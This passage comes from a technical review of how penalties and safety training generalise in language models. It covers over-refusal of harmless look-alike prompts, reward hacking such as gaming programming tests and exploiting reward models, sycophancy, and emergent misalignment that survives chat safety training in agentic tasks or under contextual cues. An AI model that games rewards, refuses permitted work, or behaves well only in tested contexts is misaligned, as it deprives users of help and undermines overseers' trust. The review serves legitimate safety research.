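where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With 25 prompts of each kind, the coupling between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high from the start and stayed fairly stable throughout training. Ordinary safety training did not teach the model to treat the two kinds of prompt separately.

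This measure has no sign, so it can show that training on one prompt strongly affects another but not whether it makes refusals more or less likely. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring the direction. Let $\bar{g}$ be the average gradient for refusing harmful requests. One step along it changes the model's preference for refusing a look-alike over answering it by

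$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(\text{refusal} \mid x')}{\pi(\text{answer} \mid x')} \approx \eta\, \big\langle g(\text{refusal} \mid x') - g(\text{answer} \mid x'),\; \bar{g} \big\rangle.$$

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients for refusing harmful requests were more similar to those for refusing look-alikes than to those for answering look-alikes. The inner product should therefore usually be positive, meaning that training the model to refuse harmful requests also pushes it towards refusing look-alikes. But both kinds of refusal use much the same words, which would make their gradients similar even if the requests had little in common. Comparing the gradients for refusing harmful requests with those for refusing ordinary requests, such as for a cake recipe, would show how much of the similarity comes from the requests rather than the shared wording.

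### Separating the requests before safety training

Lu and colleagues' remedy, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), adds a stage before ordinary safety training. It uses 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another collection, without any responses. A contrastive loss on the embeddings at a middle layer pulls prompts of the same kind together and pushes harmless and harmful prompts apart, pushing harder on pairs that are still too similar. The later layers stay frozen. The stage takes less than a minute of computing time.

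To connect embeddings with the kernel, Lu and colleagues offer a proof that, with the later layers frozen,

$$\lVert K(x', x) \rVert_F \le c\, h_{x'}^\top Q\, h_x + \text{a small remainder},$$

where $h_x$ is the embedding of prompt $x$, $c$ is a constant and $Q$ is a matrix that weights the embedding's coordinates. This bound can't hold in general. The right-hand side can be negative when two embeddings point in opposite directions, but the left-hand side is a length and can't be. The case for the method therefore rests on measurements. After the contrastive stage, the coupling between look-alikes and harmful prompts was much lower, while the other couplings changed only slightly.

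The table shows the percentage of harmless look-alikes that each model answered. The last column instead shows the percentage of the model's responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier judged safe. "Look-alikes added" means that safety training included the XSTest look-alikes.

| Model | Training | XSTest | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 73 | 72 | 75 | 75 | 72 |
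| | Look-alikes added | 75 | 69 | 76 | 75 | 77 |
| | DCR | 98 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 66 | 34 | 87 | 80 | 95 |
| | Look-alikes added | 74 | 53 | 85 | 83 | 95 |
| | DCR | 93 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 79 | 59 | 89 | 85 | 93 |
| | Look-alikes added | 84 | 59 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
| | DCR | 93 | 85 | 92 | 90 | 91 |

The XSTest prompts were part of the training, so here XSTest measures performance on familiar prompts. On the other benchmarks, DCR reduced over-refusal in all three models. It also made the smallest model safer, while the other two lost only one or two points of safety. There were other drawbacks, mainly in Llama, whose accuracy on a set of harder science questions fell from 56 to 51 per cent. A judge preferred its answers to those of the standard model in 46 per cent of comparisons.

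The harmful and harmless prompts in the contrastive stage came from different collections, so the model could have learned to tell them apart by style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because when Lu and colleagues tracked the smallest model during safety training, refusals became more likely for the harmful prompts in XSTest but not for the harmless ones, which came from the same collection.

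DCR's advantage over simply adding look-alikes to safety training is less certain. The 250 look-alikes made up about 1 per cent of that training set but a third of the prompts in the contrastive stage. Chen and colleagues used a larger share, 100 look-alikes among 500 training examples, and compared DCR with plain supervised training on three chat models. DCR led to fewer false refusals in only 7 of 15 comparisons and to lower safety scores in all six safety comparisons. However, DCR is meant to come before safety training, which these models had already had.

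Chen and colleagues' method combines a contrastive loss with a change to the gradients. When the model trains on a helpful answer to a look-alike, the method removes the parts of the gradient along the ten main directions of the refusal gradients. It had the best or equal best over-refusal score in 13 of the 15 comparisons, with safety close to that of plain training. But it leaves the gradients from harmful requests unchanged, and those still push look-alikes towards refusal, so it is not fully clear why changing the other gradients helps.

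### How the refusal itself is worded

Older models refuse in almost fixed phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72 per cent were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Fixed phrases could make refusals spread too far, because Tomihari's analysis implies that when training rewards a response, part of the update makes the same tokens more likely in every context. Each example of refusing a harmful request would then make "I'm sorry" a little more likely after any request.

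*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced one standard refusal in the training examples with 15 different phrasings and left the explanation that followed unchanged. The models then answered more harmless look-alikes, and they answered still more when trained on the explanation alone. The harmful prompts were the same each time, so over-refusal depends partly on the response that training rewards, not only on similarity between requests.

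*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model wrongly refuses, tokens that would begin a helpful answer are still among its candidates. Its method adjusts the choice between these tokens and refusals, without any training. This reduced refusals of harmless look-alikes by about 10 per cent on average and left refusals of harmful requests almost unchanged.

OpenAI used to train models mainly to choose between answering and refusing. Its newer approach, safe completions, focuses on whether the response itself is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5* safety documentation reports that the new models were more helpful and safer than the refusal-trained o3, especially on dual-use requests.

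### Words, topic or intent

A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request could be responding to particular words, the topic of the request, or what the person is trying to do. Each possibility implies a different pattern of refusals across reworded requests and harmless look-alikes.

| New request | If refusal follows words | If it follows topic | If it follows intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with the same alarming word but another topic | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
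| Harmless, on the same topic in other words | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmful, translated into another language | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

The wording of a harmless prompt clearly affects whether a model refuses it. Zhang and colleagues took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced a single word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, so most of the refusals probably didn't depend on one word alone. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. In another test, adding an alarming word to the end of harmless prompts raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding a neutral word. But in nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been responding to a changed meaning.

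Anonto and colleagues also studied rewording, using about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases. Their score is meant to measure how strongly each refusal contradicts the model's decisions on similar prompts. But it rises as the refused prompt differs more from the nearest accepted ones in its tokens and probabilities, so it measures almost the opposite of contradiction. Counting the groups in which a model refused some paraphrases and answered others would be easier to interpret.

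The best evidence that a request's topic affects refusal comes from Xue and colleagues, who removed the harm from harmful training requests and kept the rest. For example, a request for help stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions, moving further from the original each time. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests before and after refusal training with $\alpha = 0.2$.

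| Harmless version | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Free to drop several elements | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Changing the words while keeping the content made almost no difference, but dropping content did. This suggests that topic matters more than exact wording, although the paraphrases kept some key nouns. Topic can't explain everything, though, because in another comparison the same model refused 96 per cent of school maths problems after refusal training alongside about 22,000 general harmless examples. When Xue and colleagues replaced the general examples with just 248 based on the harmless versions, the model refused only 1 per cent of the maths problems, and its refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench fell from 99.9 to 59.2 per cent.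 However, it also failed to refuse 8.0 per cent of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 1.4 per cent.

Models represent something like intent, since their internal states separate harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well in many languages. Lu and colleagues found a weaker separation on XSTest, where grouping prompts by their embeddings matched the correct labels less than 76 per cent of the time at every layer. A classifier trained on the labels might do better, because their grouping method didn't use them. Even when a model separates the two kinds of request clearly, its refusals may not follow that distinction, as the failures in other languages show.

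Most of these tests used finished models, so they can't show which training examples caused a refusal. A more decisive experiment would start with a model that has had no refusal training and teach it to refuse requests on one topic in one style of wording. Before and after this training, it would measure the log-probability of the same refusal on requests that vary words, topic and intent separately. It would also include ordinary requests, to detect any general rise in refusals. Translated requests would help isolate the effect of wording, because translation changes the words but keeps the topic and intent. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) already has part of this design, with harmless requests that differ minimally from harmful ones and 16 test languages left out of its safety training.

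## Does penalising examples of a bad behaviour reduce the behaviour itself?

Penalising examples of a bad behaviour usually reduces it on new prompts of the same kind, but much less reliably when the kind of task changes. Preference training against toxic English text has made models less toxic in many other languages. But models that behaved well in chat after safety training still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to do things like edit and run code.

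Examples of the same behaviour may share no wording. An insult in Korean is as toxic as one in English. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, includes both hard-coding a program's expected test results and padding a reply with phrases that the scorer rewards.

### Searching for bad outputs in order to penalise them

Because ordinary reinforcement learning seldom penalises rare outputs, a one-in-a-million failure can survive training and still turn up often among billions of requests. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tackle this with a method called RePULSe, in which a second language model learns to write bad outputs so that training can penalise them. The second model aims at the distribution

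$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the score from a reward model, a model trained to rate responses as people would. This favours outputs that score badly but are still fairly likely under the model in training. With $\beta = 1$, for example, if two outputs are equally likely under that model and their scores differ by 3, the worse one is about 20 times as likely under $\sigma$. The target also shifts as training makes some bad outputs rarer than others. Each update adds a gradient-ascent penalty on these outputs to the ordinary policy gradient:

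$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]\right)$$

In a toy test, Zhao and colleagues had the small model DistilGPT2 complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and used a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could compute the total probability of all bad outputs exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, with almost the same average reward. The reward measured quality poorly, though, since typical completions by the end were "member member" and "contributor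 contributor".

The toy test provides little evidence about spread, because the second model could find most of the bad words, so training could penalise them directly. Zhao and colleagues also trained two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 harmful and ordinary requests, then tested them on requests left out of training. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold, which was −5 for the smaller model on a scale of roughly −7 to 7. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the total probability of bad outputs than ordinary reinforcement learning did, even though it made half as many updates to offset the second model's extra computation. With the smaller model, the advantage appeared only among runs where bad outputs were already very rare. RePULSe also did better than a version that looked for bad outputs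 among the model's own samples, so using the second model to search for them helped.

Any improvement on new requests must come from spread, but the spread may be simple. In the printed examples, the smaller model responded to four different harmful requests by saying that it didn't have "personal experiences". One stock reply can replace many harmful answers, much as a fixed refusal can. The same reward model determined which outputs counted as bad in both training and testing, so the results don't cover harmful responses that it doesn't detect.

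A preliminary experiment with the smaller model is weak evidence that a penalty on moderately bad outputs can also reduce terrible ones. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed amount from every reward below a threshold. The very worst outputs fell more when the penalty also covered moderately bad outputs than when it covered only the very worst. They suspect that the model generalised from the moderately bad outputs, but the broader penalty also applied to more responses, which could explain the result too.

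### Writing new penalties as training finds new exploits

RePULSe needs a score that recognises bad outputs, but in reward hacking the model exploits the score itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses another language model to check for exploits during training. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing short stories, two tasks that no program can mark.

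Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour and describes them as new penalties, of which at most one is added at a time. A flaw has to appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check discards a proposal that an active penalty already covers. A smaller model then checks every response in training against the active list. The reward becomes

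$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows flaw $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty lapses when no response checked in a training step triggers it.

The effect of the deduction depends on how many responses to a prompt have the flaw. Training uses a form of GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and no division by the standard deviation. If a share $q$ of the responses has the flaw, a deduction of $\lambda$ lowers the advantage of each flawed response by $\lambda(1-q)$ and raises the advantage of each other response by $\lambda q$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and 12 flawed responses, these changes are −0.125 and +0.375, so each unflawed response gains three times as much as each flawed one loses. If all 16 are flawed, the deduction leaves every advantage unchanged. A penalty introduced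 once nearly all responses have the flaw may therefore have little effect.

The table compares training on the reward model alone with training that adds the evolving penalties. The benchmarks are separate from the reward models. MindEval rates counselling from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100. "End" is the average over the last 50 steps.

| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, end | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, end |
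|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With penalties, the reward model's scores were lower but quality held up, whereas without them quality declined while the scores kept rising. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but two other judges found a similar or larger advantage in counselling.

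Over the whole run, the method produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Only one, for excessive length in stories, lapsed and had to be reinstated. Rare habits mostly disappeared within a few steps. The most common ones, including asking several questions at once and opening with filler such as "Okay, so", became much rarer but never disappeared completely.

Those counts probably understate how often a habit came back in another form. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, concern explanations the patient hadn't asked for. The first describes "psychoeducation inflation", and later ones a "mini-lecture" and "over-explaining". Perhaps the earlier penalties had lapsed, or the model had produced variants they didn't cover. The duplicate check may also have let through a new description of the same habit.

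On 1,000 conversations left out of training, replies showed more than four of the 20 habits on average when the model was trained without penalties, and fewer than two when it was trained with them. The penalties therefore carried over well to new conversations, but this count covers only habits that the method had explicitly penalised. One habit suggests that the spread to others was limited. Without penalties, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With the method, it grew in the same way despite the penalties already in force, until a penalty explicitly covered it.

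Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the penalised habits. They then trained a new counselling model on the repaired scores. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward climbed, and the exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones, so correcting the score for known exploits had not prevented new ones.

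### Does one kind of hacking share anything with another?

Reward hacking might still have something in common across tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to game programming tests. Its sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) rose by 22.5 per cent, although nothing in the training had rewarded it. By the first-order rule, a penalty reverses the effect of a reward at the same point in training, so penalising the gaming should make the model less sycophantic, at least at first.

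Their defence doesn't quite test this prediction. It uses a classifier that recognises exploits from the reward model's internal representations, and it reduces the reward for suspicious responses. In Llama 3.1 8B, 18 per cent of programs gamed the tests with this defence, compared with 57 per cent under ordinary reinforcement learning. A classifier trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others. But if the classifier checks responses to the new task, it can discourage the new exploits directly. The result would then show that detection generalises, but not whether a penalty on one exploit spreads to another.

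### Penalising English text and testing other languages

The clearest case of a behaviour falling across different wordings comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024). The researchers used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a harmless continuation to prefer and a toxic one to reject. They then gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. Averaged across the languages, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent for the multilingual model mGPT and from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The larger models may have improved less because training changed under 2 per cent of their parameters, whereas it changed all of mGPT's.

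To explain the transfer, the researchers looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines what text activates it, and a value vector, which makes certain tokens more likely when the neuron is active. They found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. Several of these promoted words on the same theme in many languages, such as words for sex in English, Spanish and Russian. Toxic prompts in different languages activated the same neurons, and activated them much less after the English training. Turning the 36 neurons down by hand, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

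Shared neurons are probably only part of the explanation. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took models that had not yet been through DPO and set only their toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. The two results are compatible, because suppressing a few neurons can have a large effect even if DPO changes those neurons only slightly and reduces toxicity mostly through changes elsewhere in the network. The features that the languages share may be spread over far more of the network than 36 neurons.

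Transfer was also uneven across languages. Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which were among the languages with the least text in its pretraining data. It fell more in languages where the model represented a sentence and its English translation similarly. Li, Yong and Bach measured this similarity by how accurately they could match sentences to their English translations using the model's representations. The correlation between this accuracy and the relative fall in toxicity was 0.73.

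Later work with other methods found weaker transfer. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on neutral sentences without penalising toxic ones. Before training, Aya Expanse 8B had an average toxicity score of 23 out of 100 across seven languages. Training on 300 Spanish sentences lowered it by 10 points, but training on 300 English sentences raised it by 2. The English sentences didn't reduce toxicity even in English, so there was no improvement to transfer to other languages. This might mean the penalty on toxic text mattered in the earlier experiment, but that experiment also used far more examples and different models.

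*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested knowledge editing, which changes selected weights without a full round of training. Edits made with English examples mostly failed to protect models against attacks in other languages, though one method worked comparatively well in Qwen2-7B.

### Safe in chat, less safe with tools

Penalising examples of a bad behaviour can stop it in similar situations without removing it elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when models learned to hack rewards in a realistic production setting, they also began to misbehave in other ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues write in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that misaligned behaviour disappeared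 from chat-like tests after this training, but up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained on some agentic tests.

This result is less surprising given how reinforcement learning samples outputs. Chat training can penalise a bad reply the model writes in chat, but it never samples a bad action in a coding tool, so any effect on such actions has to spread from the chat penalties. A chat test would miss the problem because its prompts resemble those on which the model has just learned to behave well.

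Having tools may also make it harder for models to behave safely in general. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models the same prompts and rules with and without tools. Models that followed the rules when they could only write text broke them when they could use tools. This can't fully account for Anthropic's result, though, because the 70 per cent figure compares agentic behaviour before and after the same safety training, which removed less of the problem in agentic tasks than in chat.

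Dubiński and colleagues found that a small change of context can bring misbehaviour back. They first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful or extreme answers to unrelated questions. After further training on 10,000 examples of good chat, it gave almost no such answers to the standard test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41 per cent.

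The contrast was much greater when they mixed the two kinds of data in a single round of training. With 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent good chat, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25 per cent in the Python format. The cue could also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

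These experiments all rewarded good answers without penalising bad ones. They show that a model can learn to misbehave in one context and behave well in another, and that more good examples from the second context don't necessarily change its behaviour in the first. They didn't test whether penalties would also leave the misbehaviour in place, but Anthropic's result suggests that safety training with human feedback, which normally discourages bad answers as well as encouraging good ones, can do so.

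MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, instead of penalising it, so that learning to hack wouldn't also teach the model that it was a badly behaved assistant. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. In Dubiński and colleagues' supervised experiments, however, the inoculating instruction often became a cue for misbehaviour.

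### What the training and test examples had in common

| Training | Test | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePULSe | New requests | Source of the requests, and the reward model | Fewer bad outputs than under ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Evolving penalties | New conversations | The task, and the habits that the penalties named | Under two habits per reply, against over four without penalties |
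| DPO on English text | Prompts in 17 languages | Continuing a provocative text, and toxic meaning | Toxicity fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent in mGPT |
| Safety training in chat | Agentic tasks | The model, and the misalignment it had learned | Up to 70 per cent of the misalignment remained |

In the first three cases, the model faced the same kind of situation in training and testing. In the language experiment, almost every word changed, but the model still had to continue a provocative text. The agentic tests changed what the model was doing, and much of the misbehaviour remained even when the programming tasks were in English. This suggests that changing the situation can limit the spread of a penalty's effect more than changing the wording.

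However, shared meaning alone isn't enough for a penalty to spread. Training against toxicity in English greatly reduced it in other languages, but when models had learned the same invented facts in six languages, unlearning them in one left them mostly accessible in the others. This may be because toxic words in different languages share features that the model formed over its whole original training. A short round of training on new facts may not link the languages in the same way.

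The four cases also differ in ways unrelated to similarity. Toxic text came from the models' original training, while the misalignment in Anthropic's models came from reinforcement learning that had rewarded hacks. Safety training therefore had to undo something the models had recently learned in other tasks. Unlike the penalty-only runs on mathematics, all these methods also rewarded better outputs, so some of the improvement may have come from the rewarded behaviour spreading.

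## Which kind of similarity best predicts where a penalty spreads?

No measure of similarity has been the best predictor in every test. The best evidence from real penalties favours gradients, or embeddings combined roughly as a gradient would combine them. When researchers edit single facts instead, the cosine between two embeddings predicts side effects better than the cosine between two gradients. A measure seems to predict well when it matches how the particular update changes the model.

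In theory, the inner product of two outputs' gradients should be enough to predict where a penalty spreads, because it determines the effect of a small step. But a gradient has one entry per parameter, so a single gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 32 gigabytes. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that need less memory.

### A score for preference pairs

Razin and colleagues, who showed that a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" can start to answer "Yes", also wanted to predict which preference pairs do such damage. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score needs only a forward pass, in which the model reads the text without computing gradients. The first step is to add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and to do the same for the rejected answer. CHES is the inner product of the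 two sums, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{w,k},\; \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_{w,k} \Big\|^2$$

This has the same form as the earlier condition for a DPO step to lower the preferred answer's probability, $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \|g_w\|^2$, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, each pair of tokens contributes the inner product of their embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. They set all the coefficients to 1 because most were positive in the models and datasets they checked.

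For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The model predicts the two tokens of the preferred answer from the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to (2, 1), with a squared length of 5. The rejected answer's embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). The inner product of the two sums is 3, so CHES is 3 − 5 = −2. If the rejected answer repeats its two embeddings, its sum becomes (2, 2), the inner product becomes 6, and CHES rises to +1, although its embeddings are no more similar to the preferred answer's than before.

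Length affects the score in real models too. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99 per cent of the inner products between embeddings of different answers were positive, so an extra token in the rejected answer nearly always raises CHES. The highest-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues therefore define a normalised version as well. It divides the inner product by the product of the two answers' token counts, and the squared norm of the preferred answer's summed embeddings by the square of that answer's token count. In the example, this gives −0.5 for both rejected answers.

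### Testing the score

To test CHES, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score. They took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking: the bottom, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top. They then ran DPO on each subset and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's preferred answers.

The higher a subset's score, the greater the damage, without exception. Preferred answers gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset and lost a lot in the highest-scoring one. The results were similar on a second dataset and with a different preference loss.

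Two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product of the embeddings after each answer's last token, failed the same test. Edit distance counts the token changes needed to turn one answer into the other. When Razin and colleagues chose subsets by either measure, the preferred answers gained probability in almost every subset, and the few drops were small. It makes sense that the last embedding failed, because the model computes it after predicting the whole answer, whereas training changes the predictions at every position.

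This test used the length-dependent version of CHES. A longer rejected answer also has more penalized tokens, so length could itself be a cause of the damage. Ranking the pairs by the difference in length alone would show how much the embeddings add to the prediction.

Razin and colleagues had also seen refusals fall when they trained chat models on the models' own answers. They prevented this by keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

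In this dataset, the CHES score mostly separated pairs by whether the two answers did the same thing. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. A judge that labelled each answer as a refusal or not could have sorted the pairs in much the same way. Training only on pairs with one of each, chosen using those labels, would show whether CHES adds anything beyond the labels.

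CHES is also limited to predicting how a penalty affects the preferred answer in the same pair, and doesn't predict which other answers will gain probability. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for other answers, but they say it is hard to tell from the formula what kinds of answer gain probability in general.

### Predicting the side effects of editing a fact

Research on knowledge editing has compared gradients and embeddings more directly. An edit replaces one fact in a model with another, for example by changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. Researchers call the resulting changes to other facts ripple effects. The edits in these experiments made a new answer likely, usually by calculating a change to a few weight matrices. The results may not carry over to penalties, which lower an output's probability over many small training steps.

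Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed GradSim, the cosine between the gradients of two facts' answer probabilities:

$$\text{GradSim} = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1),\; \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2)\big)$$

Log-probabilities would give the same result, because their gradients differ from these only in length, which a cosine ignores.

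They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with two methods, then checked other facts that each edit should change. GradSim correlated at up to 0.85 with how well those facts changed. Their data fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so the correlation within each cluster may be lower.

GradSim was most informative where similarity of meaning would lead to the wrong prediction. After the edit about DiCaprio, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". That sentence means the opposite of the edited fact, but the two had very similar gradients. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. The answer should have been "Arabic" after the edit, but the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edited fact's gradient. When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked about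 it in the other language, GradSim was mostly near zero and the edit rarely carried over.

However, GradSim did not correlate significantly with changes to facts that were supposed to stay the same. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is specific to facts that should change, but it also seriously limits the measure's use for predicting collateral damage.

In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) proposed CLaRE, a measure that takes less compute. It is the cosine similarity between two facts' embeddings at a single layer, taken at the last token of the subject's name. This is the last of the layers that earlier research identified as important for recalling facts, and is usually about a third of the way through the model.

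They tested both measures on three models with five editing methods. For each model, they sampled 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to check. They measured the size of the change in the log-probability of the checked fact's answer, and how far the model's whole list of logits moved. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five editing methods.

| Model | Answer's log-probability: GradSim | Answer's log-probability: CLaRE | All logits: GradSim | All logits: CLaRE |
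|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE had the higher correlation in all 30 comparisons. Its lead in Llama may be smaller than the table suggests, because the paper's separate analysis of different layers gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for the movement of all logits. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs so that the side effects covered a wide range of sizes, which tends to raise correlations, so randomly chosen pairs would probably give lower figures for both measures.

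CLaRE is also much easier to apply on a large scale because it needs less storage. For Llama 3 8B, it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact. The 11,427 facts in Baser and colleagues' collection take up less than 200 megabytes as embeddings, but would take up about 370 terabytes as full gradients.

Side effects were small when the cosine similarity between two facts was below about 0.7 and grew quickly above that. Pairs of facts above this level often had little to do with each other. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen was this similar to 1,257 other facts. In one cluster of closely linked facts, 88 per cent of the links joined facts about different subjects.

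A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a large effect. After an edit changed the model's capital of Denmark to London, the log-probability of "Stockholm" as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a cosine of 0.88. Baser and colleagues also list other pairs as showing minimal effects, but some of those log-probabilities changed by between 1 and 2.1. If they used natural logarithms, the probabilities changed by a factor of roughly three to eight.

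Gradients and embeddings may also predict different kinds of spread. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, edited GPT-J with five methods. On average, the edits changed 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed and damaged 65 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. Damage was more common when a fact's internal activations were close to those of the edited fact. The changes that should follow from an edit were most common at moderate closeness. They were also more common when pretraining had tied the two facts together in the model's parameters, but such ties were more weakly associated with damage. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that GradSim worked only for facts that should change.

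### Why an embedding can predict better than a gradient

CLaRE's advantage seems to contradict the first-order rule, which says that gradients determine how an update spreads. But the rule covers small gradient steps. An editor instead looks for a change to a weight matrix that gives one fact a new output. Let $k$ be the activation that enters the matrix for the edited fact, and $r$ the change the editor wants in the output. The simplest solution is

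$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2}.$$

For another fact with activation $k'$, the output then changes by $r\,(k \cdot k')/\|k\|^2$. If the two activations are equally long, a cosine of 0.7 means that the other fact gets 70 per cent of the edit. Real editors add terms to protect other facts, but the principle is the same. CLaRE measures similarity close to where these editors make their changes, so it should predict their side effects well. Ordinary training can change every layer, which removes this advantage.

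GradSim also differs from the first-order rule in that it uses a cosine, which discards the lengths of the gradients, instead of an inner product. If the gradients of two facts have the same cosine with an update but one is ten times as long, the rule predicts ten times the change in that fact's log-probability. CLaRE discards length too, but embeddings may vary less in length than gradients do.

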